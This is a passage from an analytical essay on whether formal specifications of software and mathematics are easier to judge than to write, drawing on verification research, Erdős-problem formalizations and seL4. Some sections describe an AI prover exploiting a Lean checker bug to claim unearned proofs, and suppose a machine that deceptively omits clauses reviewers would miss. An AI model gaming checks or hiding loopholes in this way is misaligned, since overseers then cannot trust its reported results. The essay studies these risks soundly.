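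The software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson makes the same point about consistency in a column that egdaylight quotes. She also attributes virtually all software-related accidents to unsafe requirements. If she is right, programs that break their specifications cause far less harm than programs that meet bad ones.

### Where the regress stops

Peter Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, replied that Smith had claimed too much. When a requirement is purely mathematical, such as computing the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers, people can establish rigorously that it is the right one. Ladkin acknowledged that this may be impossible for Smith's harder cases, such as missile warning or a machine that doses patients with drugs.

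He also objected to the idea that people know the world only through models. If they did, he argued, they could never tell whether a model fitted, because they would have to compare it with something they had no access to. George Berkeley had made the same objection to John Locke's theory that people perceive only ideas of objects. Since people can sometimes tell that a model fits, they must have some more direct knowledge of what it describes. This is a good reason to think that the regress ends, though in a person's knowledge rather than in another document that a prover could use.

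Ladkin described two ways to keep a specification rigorous when parts of a system are unreliable. Engineers can prove "either the hardware has failed, or the system does P", so if the system violates P, they look for the fault in the hardware and not in the program. For systems with human operators, they can prove "if the operators follow their instructions, the system does P". He knew of no similar method for handling a mistaken requirement and called requirements the logical weak point.

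Even his mathematical exception is narrower than it appears. Leftpad is a small function that adds a chosen character to the left of a text until the text reaches a given length. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* describes a version, proved correct in Lean, that adds three dashes too few in front of a Hebrew letter with several marks attached. The letter and its marks look like one character on a screen, but Unicode, the standard for storing text, represents them as several. Length is mathematical once someone has chosen what to count, but the right choice depends on what the padded text is for. Greatest common divisors are safer to specify, because almost everyone who asks for one means the same thing.

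### The user as the only oracle

Lahiri treats the user as the only oracle for a specification's correctness, and gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program that keeps one copy of each number returns 1, 2, 3, 4. A user who wanted to drop every number that occurs more than once would expect 1, 3, 4. Each reading has a short, exact formal specification. A prover can show that the two specifications differ, but neither the request nor any proof shows which one the user meant.

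Automatic measures of a specification's quality still depend on the user. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it accepts correct behaviour (A ⊆ S in the terms above) and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour (S ⊆ A). His measures estimate both from tests, each of which pairs an input with a correct output. A specification counts as sound if it accepts every pair, and its completeness is the share of deliberately altered outputs that it rejects. Somebody who knows the intent has to supply or approve the correct outputs in advance, and the tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to include.

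Experiments, as well as people, can show that a world model is wrong. Smith's example is a robot that builds a three-dimensional model of a wheel passing on a conveyor belt and then reaches for it. The claw closes on the wheel only if the model is accurate enough. This kind of feedback requires a setting in which people can recover from mistakes. Smith was speaking to a symposium on accidental nuclear war, and he hoped the missile defence system he had in mind would never get a real test. He argued that a simulation cannot replace a real test because it is itself built on a model.

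Experiments also have little to offer on questions of value, such as how much risk of failure is acceptable in a power grid.

### The cost of judging by rewriting

The regress affects writing a specification as well as judging one. The writer has no formal definition of A to work from either, and must at some point decide that the draft is good enough. Neither task is fully mechanical, but one may still take more work than the other.

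There is also an upper limit on the cost of judging. A judge who receives a specification S can put it aside, write a second specification S′ for the same purpose, and have a prover compare the two. If the prover shows that they allow exactly the same behaviours, the judge can trust S as much as their own work. So

cost of judging ≤ cost of writing + cost of the equivalence proof.

An engineer can judge a machine's specification S for a payment system by writing their own, S′, and proving the two equivalent. If writing S′ would take ten days and obtaining the proof two more, judging S never needs to take more than twelve days. An untrusted machine can search for the proof. If safety is the only concern, the engineer needs to prove only that S′ allows every behavior that S allows (S ⊆ S′).

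By the same reasoning, checking an answer is never harder than solving the problem from scratch. Since one can always judge a specification by rewriting it, the claim that judging is as hard as writing must mean that no way of judging takes substantially less work than rewriting. That requires an argument against every shortcut, or at least evidence that the shortcuts people have tried save little work, and the regress provides neither.

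In the richer logics that engineers use for specifications, no algorithm can settle every question of equivalence, so a prover comparing S and S′ may find neither a proof nor a difference. If it finds a difference, the judge still has to decide which version is right, although one specific behaviour is easier to judge than a whole document. And if S and S′ omit the same condition, they will agree and both be wrong. Smith's point about relative consistency applies to two specifications as well as to a specification and a program. How much this matters depends on whether the two writers make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes also limit automated comparisons of independently written specifications.

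Writing S′ may help the judge more than comparing it with S does. Berry and Wing (1984) considered two methods that had produced good software, one starting from a specification and the other from a prototype. They suggested, only as a possible explanation, that both work mainly because the implementation is then the second time someone thinks carefully through the problem. If so, a judge who writes S′ gets a similar benefit and may notice things that a reader of S would miss. A judge who skips the writing would then save time partly by thinking less about the problem.

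The limit also bears on the fourth premise, which compares judging a specification with producing the output. If writing a specification and proving equivalence together take less work than producing the output, judging the specification must take less work too. This condition is plausible for a system like seL4, where the proofs alone took years of work, if people do everything by hand. It fails when a machine produces the output in minutes and people still need days to write the specification. The premise then holds only if there is an easier way to judge the specification.

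### Answering questions about A without defining it

People can often tell whether a behaviour is acceptable without being able to define what makes it so, which may offer an easier way to check a specification. Native speakers notice ungrammatical sentences, although few could write down the grammar. Similarly, a user who could never write a formal definition of A may still judge correctly whether a particular behaviour belongs to it.

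TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, generates several candidate programs from a request, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user about those. For a request to find the elements that two lists share, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who answers no settles a clause of the specification, that each shared element should appear only once, without reading or writing any formal language. The system then discards the programs that keep duplicates.

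In a controlled study, 15 professional developers correctly evaluated AI-generated code 84% of the time with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it, and with less mental effort. The study was small and used short benchmark problems. It is also only indirect evidence about judging formal specifications, because the developers were judging code. Still, it suggests that a few well-chosen questions can reveal much of a developer's intent with little effort.

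In the best case, the user has to answer only a few such questions. Suppose the right specification is among 1,000 candidates and each answer eliminates half of those that remain. Ten answers are then enough to identify it, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Writing the specification could easily take longer than giving ten answers. But if the right specification is not among the candidates, the answers will lead to one that merely agrees with the user on the cases asked about. As with bugs in code, a single "no" about a behaviour that S allows proves that S has a loophole, but a "yes" does not rule out loopholes elsewhere.

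People can therefore learn something about whether S matches A by answering questions, even if they can't define A. This method still assumes that the user has an answer to give. TiCoder accepts "Undef" as well as yes and no, which is sensible because the user may not have made up their mind on some questions.

### Intent that nobody has settled

Le Charlier and Flener treat the correctness of a useful program as an objective fact. That seems to require A to exist before anyone looks for it, so that a judge can be right or wrong about it. Experience with real projects gives some reason to doubt that A exists beforehand.

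*Specifications Don't Exist*, from the formal-methods company Galois, includes a project scoper's account of writing specifications with clients. The client has never thought about whether the specification should allow some behaviour, and has no view when told that allowing it would mean permitting another behaviour too. Already having a document often doesn't help. When Galois reports that a system departs from its specification, clients may reply that the difference doesn't matter, or that they changed that part six months ago.

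The essay goes further and claims that for most systems no precise, coherent specification can be written at all. Its main example is PDF, which has a well-maintained standard and many programs that read it. Users tend to blame the program when a file won't open, so every program tries to repair faulty files, each slightly differently. In a large collection of PDFs, Galois could classify some files as clearly good and others as clearly bad, but could not classify most of them. The company spent several years on a formal specification, but the result neither matches what existing programs do nor describes what the people who wrote it think programs should do.

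"Don't exist" is a little too strong. Someone could write a strict formal definition of PDF and declare every file that doesn't meet it invalid. But that would exclude a large share of the files people open every day, and few people would accept it. So a formal S is possible, but no agreed A exists for it to match. The essay rests on the experience of one company, Galois, which may see unusually tangled systems. Even so, the PDF case is hard to dismiss, because it had so much in its favour, including a standards body that worked closely with the project.

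*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), a user study, shows how intent can take shape during judging. Nine practitioners who build products on language models were asked to write automatic checks for a model's output. The model had to extract up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence. Participants marked outputs as good or bad, chose criteria for a good output, and received machine-written checks to match.

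The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading led them to change those criteria, an effect Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two participants at first rejected any output with an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing how the outputs varied, both decided to accept outputs if most entities were proper nouns. Another noticed that the model sometimes turned a hashtag such as "#Nike" into the entity "Nike", and had to decide whether that was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said.

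Someone who believes that A exists in advance can explain part of this. Perhaps the participant with the hashtag question already had a preference and needed an example to notice it. One of the two participants who graded outputs before choosing criteria reported finding rules that were not in the written prompt, which also sounds like discovery. The proper nouns case is harder to explain this way, because the two participants applied one standard and then relaxed it in response to what the model did. They seem to have changed their minds about what they would accept, although they may have realised that their first standard was careless. One participant also twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades, so a record of someone's answers can differ from what that person thinks.

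Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have made the criteria settle, since the participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. Their study cannot show this, because each participant had at most 40 minutes with the tool and only three of the nine went back for another round. They compare the process to teachers revising a marking scheme while grading, and to courts, where new cases keep raising new questions. The teaching example also offers some hope, because most marking schemes stop changing before the grading is finished.

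What people accept can also depend on what engineers are able to build. In *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, Swartout and Balzer (1982) opposed the view that a specification should be complete before implementation begins. They gave two reasons and worked through both using the controller of a package-routing machine. First, a technical limitation may force a change to the specification. For example, the specification of a stack, a store from which a program removes the newest item first, might set no limit on size. If programmers implement the stack as an array, a fixed block of memory, the specification may have to permit a full stack to refuse new items. Second, an implementation may suggest an improvement. For example, programmers who reuse an existing pattern-matching routine for an editor's search command may find that it supports wild cards, which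 stand for any text, and add them to the specification.

In both cases, the original specification matched what people wanted at the time. They would have preferred the unlimited stack, but accepted the limited one once they knew what an unlimited one would involve. So A can depend on which options are available and what each involves. A judge who sees only the specification may not know this, and may approve a requirement that nobody would insist on after learning what it takes to meet it.

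### When the people concerned disagree

So far A has been the set of behaviours acceptable to "the people concerned", which assumes that they always agree. In the study by Shankar and colleagues, every participant had a criterion against hashtags in the output. One participant meant that the model should not extract "Nike" from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted "Nike" extracted without the hashtag symbol. Both received the same code check, which looked for the symbol and matched the second participant's grades but not the first's.

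These two were working separately, so they didn't need to agree. If they had been colleagues specifying one product, each would have had a set of acceptable behaviours, A₁ and A₂. They could have combined the sets by allowing only what both accepted, the intersection A₁ ∩ A₂. But for a tweet that mentions "#Nike", one set requires the entity and the other forbids it, a conflict concealed by their agreement on the sentence "no hashtags". The intersection is therefore empty, and no program can satisfy both people.

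Smith describes a longer chain of differences. The people want peace, and the President takes that to mean a strong defence. The Defense Department takes a strong defence to mean nuclear weapons systems, whose designers ask for control systems that monitor radar. Computer companies receive a request for systems that respond to six radar patterns, and finally a technician writes a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four on a wire. The program could do everything the technician intended and still make peace less likely. Smith asks whose intent counts, and raises the possibility that the standard is what people would say twenty years later should have been intended.

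The specifications in this chain also become easier to state formally towards the technician's end. It is simple to write and check a formal statement about two volts and four, but not one about peace. Smith saw a similar tendency in systems with human operators, whose designers often specify internal actions, such as raising the voltage on a line, instead of the external effect that people care about, such as launching a missile only if an attack is real. A judge who compares the specification with the engineer's request may correctly find that they match without having examined the rest of the chain.

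Voting, bargaining or letting one person decide can each produce a single set from several. The result depends on the method, and people who disagree about the specification may also disagree about the method. Ammann's planned research on deliberation and bargaining addresses this problem, but even a successful method would not give a judge a fact about what everyone wanted.

### What a correct judgment could mean

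If A has gaps, the definition of faithfulness needs adjusting. Every behaviour belongs to one of three sets: G, the behaviours that the people concerned accept; R, those they reject; and O, those on which they have no settled view. A cautious standard requires S ⊆ G, so the specification allows nothing in O. A more permissive one requires only that S and R have no behaviour in common. When O is empty, both standards reduce to S ⊆ A.

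Under the cautious standard, a PDF reader would refuse every file that Galois could not classify, which was most of the collection. Under the permissive one, it would open all of those files, including any that an attacker had made to exploit the way readers repair faulty files. Neither standard is correct in general. The cautious standard suits systems where a single bad behaviour could be disastrous and refusing to act does little harm. For a system such as a power grid, where refusing to act is also dangerous, people may have to settle the open cases before anyone can judge the specification.

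A judge can still be clearly right or wrong about much of this. Approving a specification that allows something in R is an error, whatever the state of O, and so is treating an open case as settled. In Smith's factoring example, a judge who asks what the program should do with 13 has found a decision that someone must make, and the judge is correct if they report that decision as open. The user may then choose an error message, or decide that the program should return 1 and 13 after all.

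Once people have made such a choice, a specification is "correct" only in the sense that it matches a decision the right people made with adequate information. This is a weaker standard than agreement with a fact that existed all along, and it applies only from the time of the decision. If experience changes people's minds, as it did for the practitioners who relaxed their rule on proper nouns, a specification that was faithful in March may no longer be faithful in June, even though its text hasn't changed. That doesn't make the March judgment wrong, but the proof now guarantees something people no longer want.

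Open cases also affect how judging compares with writing. A writer has to find them and then get somebody to decide them. A judge may not have to find them if whoever supplies the specification lists them honestly, but deciding them takes just as much thought. Judging can still take much less work than writing when there are few open cases. When they make up most of the work, as they seem to with PDF, a finished draft helps less, and it may lead a judge to accept the writer's decisions without noticing that they were decisions.

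## Finding one loophole and ruling out all of them

A specification can be wrong in what it contains or in what it leaves out. One short problem in ProverBench, a test set for AI provers, has both faults. It claims that whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy satisfy x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, point out that x and u are swapped, and the left side should be u + x√3. For n = 1, the printed formula gives x = 2 and u = 1, so y = 5, but then the two sides of the original equation are 28 and 40. The corrected formula gives x = 1 and y = 4, which makes both sides 16.

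The Lean version also fails to state that u equals y − 2x. It only declares u as a whole number, so u could be any whole number. A reader who compares each line of the Lean statement with the original problem could miss this, because the fault is a missing line. Here u appears in the formula, so a careful reader may wonder where it came from. Often there is no such clue, because the missing requirement is about something the specification never mentions.

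### Wrong clauses and missing clauses

A wrong clause gives the reader something to test, even when the error isn't obvious. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, maintained by Google DeepMind. One definition in the collection was meant to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, and it required coefficient number i to be odd for every i. No polynomial met this definition, although it looks like a literal translation. Lean gives every polynomial infinitely many coefficients, all zero beyond the highest power, and zero is even. A reader who didn't know this about Lean could still have found the mistake by trying the definition on any polynomial.

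Automatic checks can help find faults of this kind. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran such checks on about 10,000 problems from five test sets and their variants, searching for values that refute a theorem, assumptions that contradict each other, and risky arithmetic, such as subtractions that Lean cuts off at zero. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with a mechanical proof that the statement was defective. To find mismatches of meaning, the researchers used language models, whose findings people still have to verify.

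To notice that a clause is missing, a reader needs information from outside the specification. Comparing the specification line by line with a source document can reveal a requirement that the formal version lacks, but if the source lacks it too, the reader has to think of it unaided.

Missing clauses can also be harder to notice afterwards. People tend to notice when a specification is too strict because nobody can meet it, whereas they see successes when it is too loose. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 unprovable statements in a widely used test set, and others that were much simpler than the problems they came from. A prover that solves one of the simplified statements gets full credit.

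### What counts as access to a computer

The security specification that Tegmark and Omohundro call easy to write, that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, is a good place to look for missing clauses. A first version might be:

for every session s, if s is open, then someone presented credentials c for s, and c is valid.

Hardly anyone would object to this requirement. Its most obvious loophole is that a computer that admits nobody satisfies it, just as an empty list satisfied the first sorting specification. We can close that loophole by adding a clause that people with valid credentials must get in. The remaining loopholes depend on what the words mean.

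On the narrowest reading, "access" means opening a login session. This leaves out an outsider who never logs in but makes a program already running on the machine send private files. A wider reading would cover reading or changing any data on the computer, but then a public web page breaks the rule, because visitors read it without credentials. Somebody would have to classify every file correctly as public or private. The widest reading would forbid an outsider to learn or influence anything. No computer with a login screen can comply, because an outsider learns from a rejected attempt that one password is wrong. None of these readings clearly covers an outsider who overloads the machine so that its owner can't use it.

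"Valid" might mean that the credentials match the computer's records. Then a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials, and so does a former employee whose account nobody closed. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code protecting US nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was "00000000". A system with that code could still satisfy the specification. "Valid" might instead mean that the person presenting the credentials is the one who was supposed to have them. But the computer can't observe this directly, so a proof would need a world model of who holds what. The specification would also have to drop the word "impossible", because a guess sometimes succeeds. One random guess at an eight-digit code has a 1 in 100 million chance of being right, and somebody must decide how many guesses to allow and what overall risk is acceptable.

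The specification also depends on what "computer" means. If the word covers only the operating system, the specification leaves out a person who removes the disk and reads it on another machine. If it covers everything inside the case, it leaves out backups held elsewhere. Even if it covers every copy of the data, it leaves out the people who look after those copies, and an outsider may be able to deceive them.

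Tegmark and Omohundro probably didn't intend their sentence as a complete account of computer security, since elsewhere in the paper they call for tamper detection and formal models of what an attacker can do. They are right that the sentence is easy to write, but judging whether it is sufficient takes knowledge of how computers and organisations fail that the sentence doesn't contain.

### The odds of thinking of everything

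Suppose that 20 requirements matter for a login system, and that a reviewer thinks of each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. This is a generous assumption, given how varied the omissions above are. The chance that the reviewer thinks of all 20 is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Finding one omission is far easier than finding all of them, so a review can find omissions and still leave a loophole. If the specification lacks three of the 20 requirements, the reviewer will notice at least one about 99.99% of the time, but all three only 86% of the time.

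A second reviewer helps a lot if the two miss requirements independently. Both then overlook a given requirement with probability 0.05² = 0.0025, and the chance that together they catch all 20 is 0.9975²⁰, or about 95%. But two engineers who learned from the same textbooks may overlook the same things. In the table, each reviewer still misses 5% of requirements, and the share of that 5% that no reviewer would think of varies.

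| Share of misses common to all reviewers | Two reviewers miss nothing | Upper limit, however many reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 100% |
| One fifth | 79% | 82% |
| Half | 59% | 60% |
| All | 36% | 36% |

If reviewers share half of their misses, a hundred of them do hardly better than two. People who want more assurance would then need a different kind of reviewer, such as a locksmith or a former fraudster.

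The person who wrote the specification also counts as a reviewer. An honest writer who is as skilled as the reviewer but has different blind spots raises the chance of ruling out every loophole to 95%. But if a machine writes the specification to deceive and can predict what the reviewer will overlook, it can leave out exactly that, and the chance falls back to 36%.

Projects differ in how they check formal versions of mathematical statements. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a set of 68 open conjectures, machines formalized 18 of the statements and one author reviewed each for fidelity. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), another set of open problems, used two AI reviewers for each of its 200 formal statements. One compared the statement with its source clause by clause, while the other looked for an easy proof or refutation through a loophole. These tasks suit different errors, wrong clauses and missing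 clauses respectively, and giving reviewers different tasks should reduce the overlap in what they miss. Some overlap probably remains, since both reviewers are language models.

### What a strong search does with an omission

An omission from a specification may do little harm when the people building the system share the intent behind it. A programmer asked for a login system would protect the password file whether or not the specification mentioned it. A machine that searches for any program meeting the specification might leave the file unprotected, unless its training happened to make it add such protections.

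A rough calculation shows how much the strength of the search matters. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the programs that meet a specification exploit a loophole. A producer who picks one of these programs at random will pick a harmful one 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that a machine generates 10,000 of them and keeps the one with the best score for speed or cost, and that programs exploiting the loophole always score better. The chance that it keeps a harmful one is

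1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ > 0.9999.

The argument depends on the assumption about scores, because searching longer would not favour harmful programs if they scored no better than the rest. But meeting a requirement that somebody forgot to write down often takes extra work. Encrypting stored passwords does, for example, so a search for the program that requires the least work will tend to leave encryption out.

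The proof doesn't reveal the omission, and it may even make things worse if people test a program less thoroughly once they have a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro argue from a theorem of Kurt Gödel's that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and that a sufficiently powerful AGI may well find that way. Their argument is about systems without proofs, but an AGI capable of this could presumably also find a harm that the specification doesn't exclude.

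Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let a command report success although no complete proof had passed the checker. At least three proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it. They conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that increases their reward. Three proofs are weak evidence for such a general claim, and the flaw was in the software around the checker, not in a specification. Still, the model found the flaw instead of a proof, and the result counted as a success until people looked more closely.

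### Proofs of the wrong theorem

Mathematics is a good place to test these worries. The formal statement of a problem serves as the specification, and mathematicians often care enough about the original problem to notice when a proof settles a different one.

In late November 2025, Aristotle, Harmonic's AI prover, proved a formal version of problem 124 from a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems. In Lean Zulip's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion among users of Lean, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew Erdős's problems to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy". He suspected a fault in the formal version, which came from DeepMind's collection. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the statement did contain an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it.

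The more important mismatch was an older one, between two versions of the question that Erdős had asked. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, explained this in the discussion. Aristotle had solved the easier version, which Erdős published in two fairly obscure problem collections in 1997. The proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder version, from a 1996 paper by Erdős and three others. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao, who attributed the difference to a key hypothesis that Erdős had omitted from the easier version. Without that hypothesis, the problem follows from a known result called Brown's criterion, but nobody had noticed this until the mathematician Boris Alexeev tried Aristotle on the problem.

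Bloom was less sure that Erdős had made a slip. He thought Erdős might have known the easy argument and miswritten the question, but he called this pure speculation, since the 1996 paper doesn't mention the argument either. In any case, someone comparing the Lean statement with the website would have found the extra assumption but missed the larger problem, because the website had copied the easy version.

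Problem 728, which Aristotle settled in January 2026, raised a different difficulty. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the website's wording was vague and that Erdős's intended meaning was unclear. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) therefore lists the result as an answer to a strengthened formulation that people took to capture the intended question. Somebody had to choose that formulation, and the proof could not show that it matched what Erdős meant.

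The largest count comes from Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a research system built on Google's Gemini, on 700 of Erdős's problems that the website listed as open. Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, so no proof checker was involved. Its own verifier passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Human graders found 12 of these ambiguous. They judged 63 of the other 200 technically correct, but only 13 addressed the problem Erdős had meant.

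The other 50 were valid answers to unintended readings. Some of these readings came from errors on the website or in Erdős's own papers, but most came from ambiguous terms, because Aletheia had not received the website's list of conventions. The ambiguity is easy to fix, but the errors are harder, as problem 75 shows. The problem is to find a certain kind of infinite graph (a set of points with some pairs joined) that needs ℵ₁ colours if joined points are to have different colours. ℵ₁ is the first infinity larger than that of the whole numbers. Aletheia's solution was correct and not trivial, and Feng and colleagues did not learn that the question was flawed until they consulted outside experts. The website had copied it accurately from a 1995 paper in which Erdős misstated his own problem. For a stronger form of the question, they state the missing condition that the graph must also have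 only ℵ₁ points.

Selection probably explains part of why 50 of the 63 correct answers didn't address the intended problem. If 30 of 1,000 open problems have a loophole that makes them easy, a prover that solves all 30 and 10 of the sound ones will have 40 successes. Three-quarters of those successes will concern flawed statements, although only 3% of the statements are flawed. As the real task gets harder, loopholes account for a larger share of apparent successes. *Formal Conjectures* similarly reports that when people inspect what automated provers have proved or disproved across the collection, they mostly find misformalizations, meaning formal statements that don't capture the intended mathematics.

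Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations in that collection. In 252 (87%), the source was accurate and explicit, and the translation was wrong. In another 23 the source relied on unstated conventions, and in 16 the source itself was wrong. These figures cover only the errors that people found, and they may understate the last two groups because comparing a translation with its source would not reveal them. A separate audit of 100 statements from a collection that requires human review found at least 14 unfaithful. Only three of these, which were weaker than intended, could have let a prover succeed at the wrong task. Of the others, seven changed the problem slightly but left it at least as hard, and four were unprovable.

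There have also been successes. People wrote formal statements of the Jacobian conjecture and the Hopf problem before anyone had solved them. When solutions appeared in 2026, formal proofs of those statements confirmed both. Writing the statement first prevents anyone from fitting it to the proof. But a specification for new software hasn't had the decades of expert attention that famous problems like these have.

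Looking for errors takes effort even where they are uncommon. A participant in a Lean Zulip discussion (2026) had argued for machine formalization in a project, but others rejected the idea because of the work needed to verify that the statements were right.

### Confirming a loophole that someone has exhibited

Defenders of the proposal can point out that all these mismatches were caught, and that loopholes, like bugs in code, are easier to confirm than to find. The mathematical cases partly support this. Aristotle's proof of problem 124 was short enough to raise suspicion. A draft of problem 918 asked for a graph in which every part of a certain size needs exactly ℵ₀ colours (ℵ₀ is the size of the set of whole numbers). DeepMind's prover AlphaProof found a trivial solution, which helped reveal that Erdős had meant "at most ℵ₀", as one of his two papers on the question states.

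An absurdly easy solution is a useful sign of a loophole, but the solution to problem 75 looked like real mathematics, and the graders needed specialists to tell them that anything was wrong. A machine deliberately hiding a loophole would try to produce that kind of solution.

In the login example, some loopholes are easy to confirm. If an outsider without a password displays the contents of a private file, nobody will dispute that the specification was too weak. But suppose someone shows that the computer takes slightly longer to reject a wrong password when the user name exists, so outsiders can work out who has an account. Everyone can confirm the measurement, but they may disagree about whether it matters. It could matter on a hospital's system, where it could reveal who is a patient.

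Confirming a loophole also depends on someone showing it to the people in charge before anyone exploits it, which a paid tester will do but a thief won't.

### Specifications that bound all behaviour

A more ambitious reply is that nobody needs to list the attacks at all. The essay *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* argues this for attacks in which an outsider gets a computer to run the outsider's own code. People keep inventing new attacks of this kind. But suppose engineers have proved that a program meets a specification that forbids at least one behaviour the machine could otherwise produce. An outsider who could run any code they liked could make the machine produce that behaviour. The proof rules this out, so no attack can give an outsider that power.

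The essay's example is an internet service that adds positive numbers. Its specification might require the right sum every time, or only that each answer be positive. Meeting either specification rules out an attacker who can run any code, because that attacker could make the service return zero. But an attacker with less control may still do damage that the weaker specification allows. For example, a flaw that let an attacker choose any positive answer would not violate it, and anyone who relied on the sums would get wrong ones.

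The argument works better for the login example than one might expect. Even on the narrow reading of "access", an outsider who could run arbitrary code on the machine could open a session without credentials. A proof that no outsider can open a session without credentials therefore rules out every attack of this kind within the part of the system it covers, although the specification mentions none of them. The proof doesn't rule out a program that gives an outsider private files, because the outsider can read them without opening a session.

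A tighter specification can deal with that too, by listing the few actions that are permitted instead of trying to list every forbidden one. It could require the computer to send only a login prompt or a rejection notice to anyone who hasn't yet presented valid credentials. Any route by which file contents reach an outsider through the network would then violate the specification, including routes nobody has thought of.

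Omissions are also easier to notice in a list of permissions than in a list of prohibitions, where a forgotten item leaves a loophole without any warning. When a useful action is missing from the permissions, the machine refuses to do it and people complain. If the writer forgot about password resets, for example, the first user to forget a password would report the problem.

A list of permissions covers only the aspects of behaviour that the specification describes. The list above limits what the computer sends but not when, so it still allows the delay that reveals user names. The essay concedes that people sometimes overlook a whole dimension, such as secrets that leak through timing. Using a stolen password or carrying away the disk doesn't violate the specification either.

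Reviewers therefore still have to think of what is missing, but they can consider a few broad dimensions instead of many separate attacks. If 20 requirements shrink to five, a reviewer who thinks of each with probability 0.95 covers them all 77% of the time instead of 36%. How far the list shrinks depends on the system. A login screen needs only a couple of responses to a stranger. The essay accepts that people will probably give a superintelligent system so much freedom in making plans that no concise specification could cover it. A short list of permitted actions for such a system would exclude most of what people wanted it to do, and reviewers would again have to check every item on a long one.

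## Which specifications are easier to judge than the system

Some specifications are far easier to judge than the systems that meet them. In a small example from Tegmark, a neural network had learned to add numbers, but nobody knew what algorithm it used. An automated method analyzed the network and produced Python code that did the same job, and a proof in Dafny then showed that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The specification is one line, f(a, b) = a + b, and anyone who can add can judge it. To get the same assurance from the network itself, a person would have to work out what its weights do.

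The fourth premise is clearly true here. But addition is an unusually favourable case, because everyone who asks for a sum means the same thing.

### The seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler

A larger verified system, the C compiler CompCert, gives a more realistic comparison. Xavier Leroy, who led the work, reported in 2009 that its formal development ran to 42,000 lines. About 10% of these defined the languages involved, 14% defined the compiler's algorithms and 76% were proof.

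| System | Specification | Code | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 4,900 lines | 8,700 lines | 200,000 lines |
| CompCert | about 4,200 lines | about 5,900 lines | about 31,900 lines |

The specifications of seL4 and CompCert are much shorter than their proofs. seL4's is about a fortieth as long as its proof, so people save a great deal of reading by leaving the proof to a checker. They save much less by reading the specification instead of the code, because seL4's specification is 56% as long as its C code and CompCert's is about 71% as long as its algorithms. If a line of seL4's specification takes twice as long to understand as a line of C, reading the specification takes slightly longer than reading the code.

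Reading the code would still give less assurance, because a reader can easily miss a bug in 8,700 lines of C. The specification is also simpler because it can leave out how the kernel does things. For example, its scheduling rule requires only that the kernel pick some thread (a strand of work that shares the processor with others) that is ready to run, while the C code has to keep queues and compare priorities. But a judge should notice that a kernel that always passed over the most urgent thread would satisfy this rule.

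The top theorem of each proof fits in a sentence, but the sentence relies on many definitions. seL4's theorem is that the C code does only what the specification allows. To understand it, a reader needs the specification, a formal account of what C programs do, and a definition of which events in the two match. CompCert's theorem is roughly that the compiled program behaves as the source program does, provided the source program does nothing undefined. Understanding that requires definitions of the C language, the machine's assembly language, observable behaviour and undefined behaviour. Some of CompCert's 4,200 lines describe intermediate languages that the theorem doesn't mention, so a judge can skip those.

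Even careful definitions can fail to match the real system. The opinion article *It's the Specification, Stupid!* observes that formally verified software quite often contains alarming bugs, and cites a study of CompCert's trusted base as an example. It attributes such bugs to the gap between a specification, however precise, and the machine and surroundings it describes.

### When specifying is as much work as programming

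Wentworth wrote on the forum LessWrong that specifying what a program should do is usually about as hard as writing the program. He called this the fundamental reason nobody uses formal verification.

The seL4 figures don't support that explanation. The team spent about four person-months on the specification, a little over two person-years on designing and writing the kernel, and about 20 person-years on the proofs. The specification therefore took roughly a seventh as much effort as the kernel, and the proofs took most of the total. This is only one project, and its specifiers were experts who could draw on the design work, so some of the thinking behind the specification was probably counted as design. The figures also measure the effort of writing the specification, and judging it might take more or less.

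How much work a specification saves its reader depends on how much of the program concerns how to do the task rather than what should happen. Most of a sorting program's code concerns method, such as how to sort quickly in little memory, and the specification can leave all of that out. But if a payroll program contains 300 rules about overtime, sick leave and holiday pay, its specification needs the same 300 rules, so it amounts to a second payroll program in another language.

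Sometimes a working program already records people's decisions about what a system should do. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating a program from C into Rust. The specification can require the new program to be equivalent to the old one and free of certain kinds of security flaw. A company that has used its payroll program for years can accept the equivalence requirement without writing out 300 rules, although the new program will then reproduce any mistakes in the old one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that equivalence is easy to define in some cases but harder when the two programs have very different structures. The security requirement also needs an account of what an attacker can do.

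### One specification for many programs

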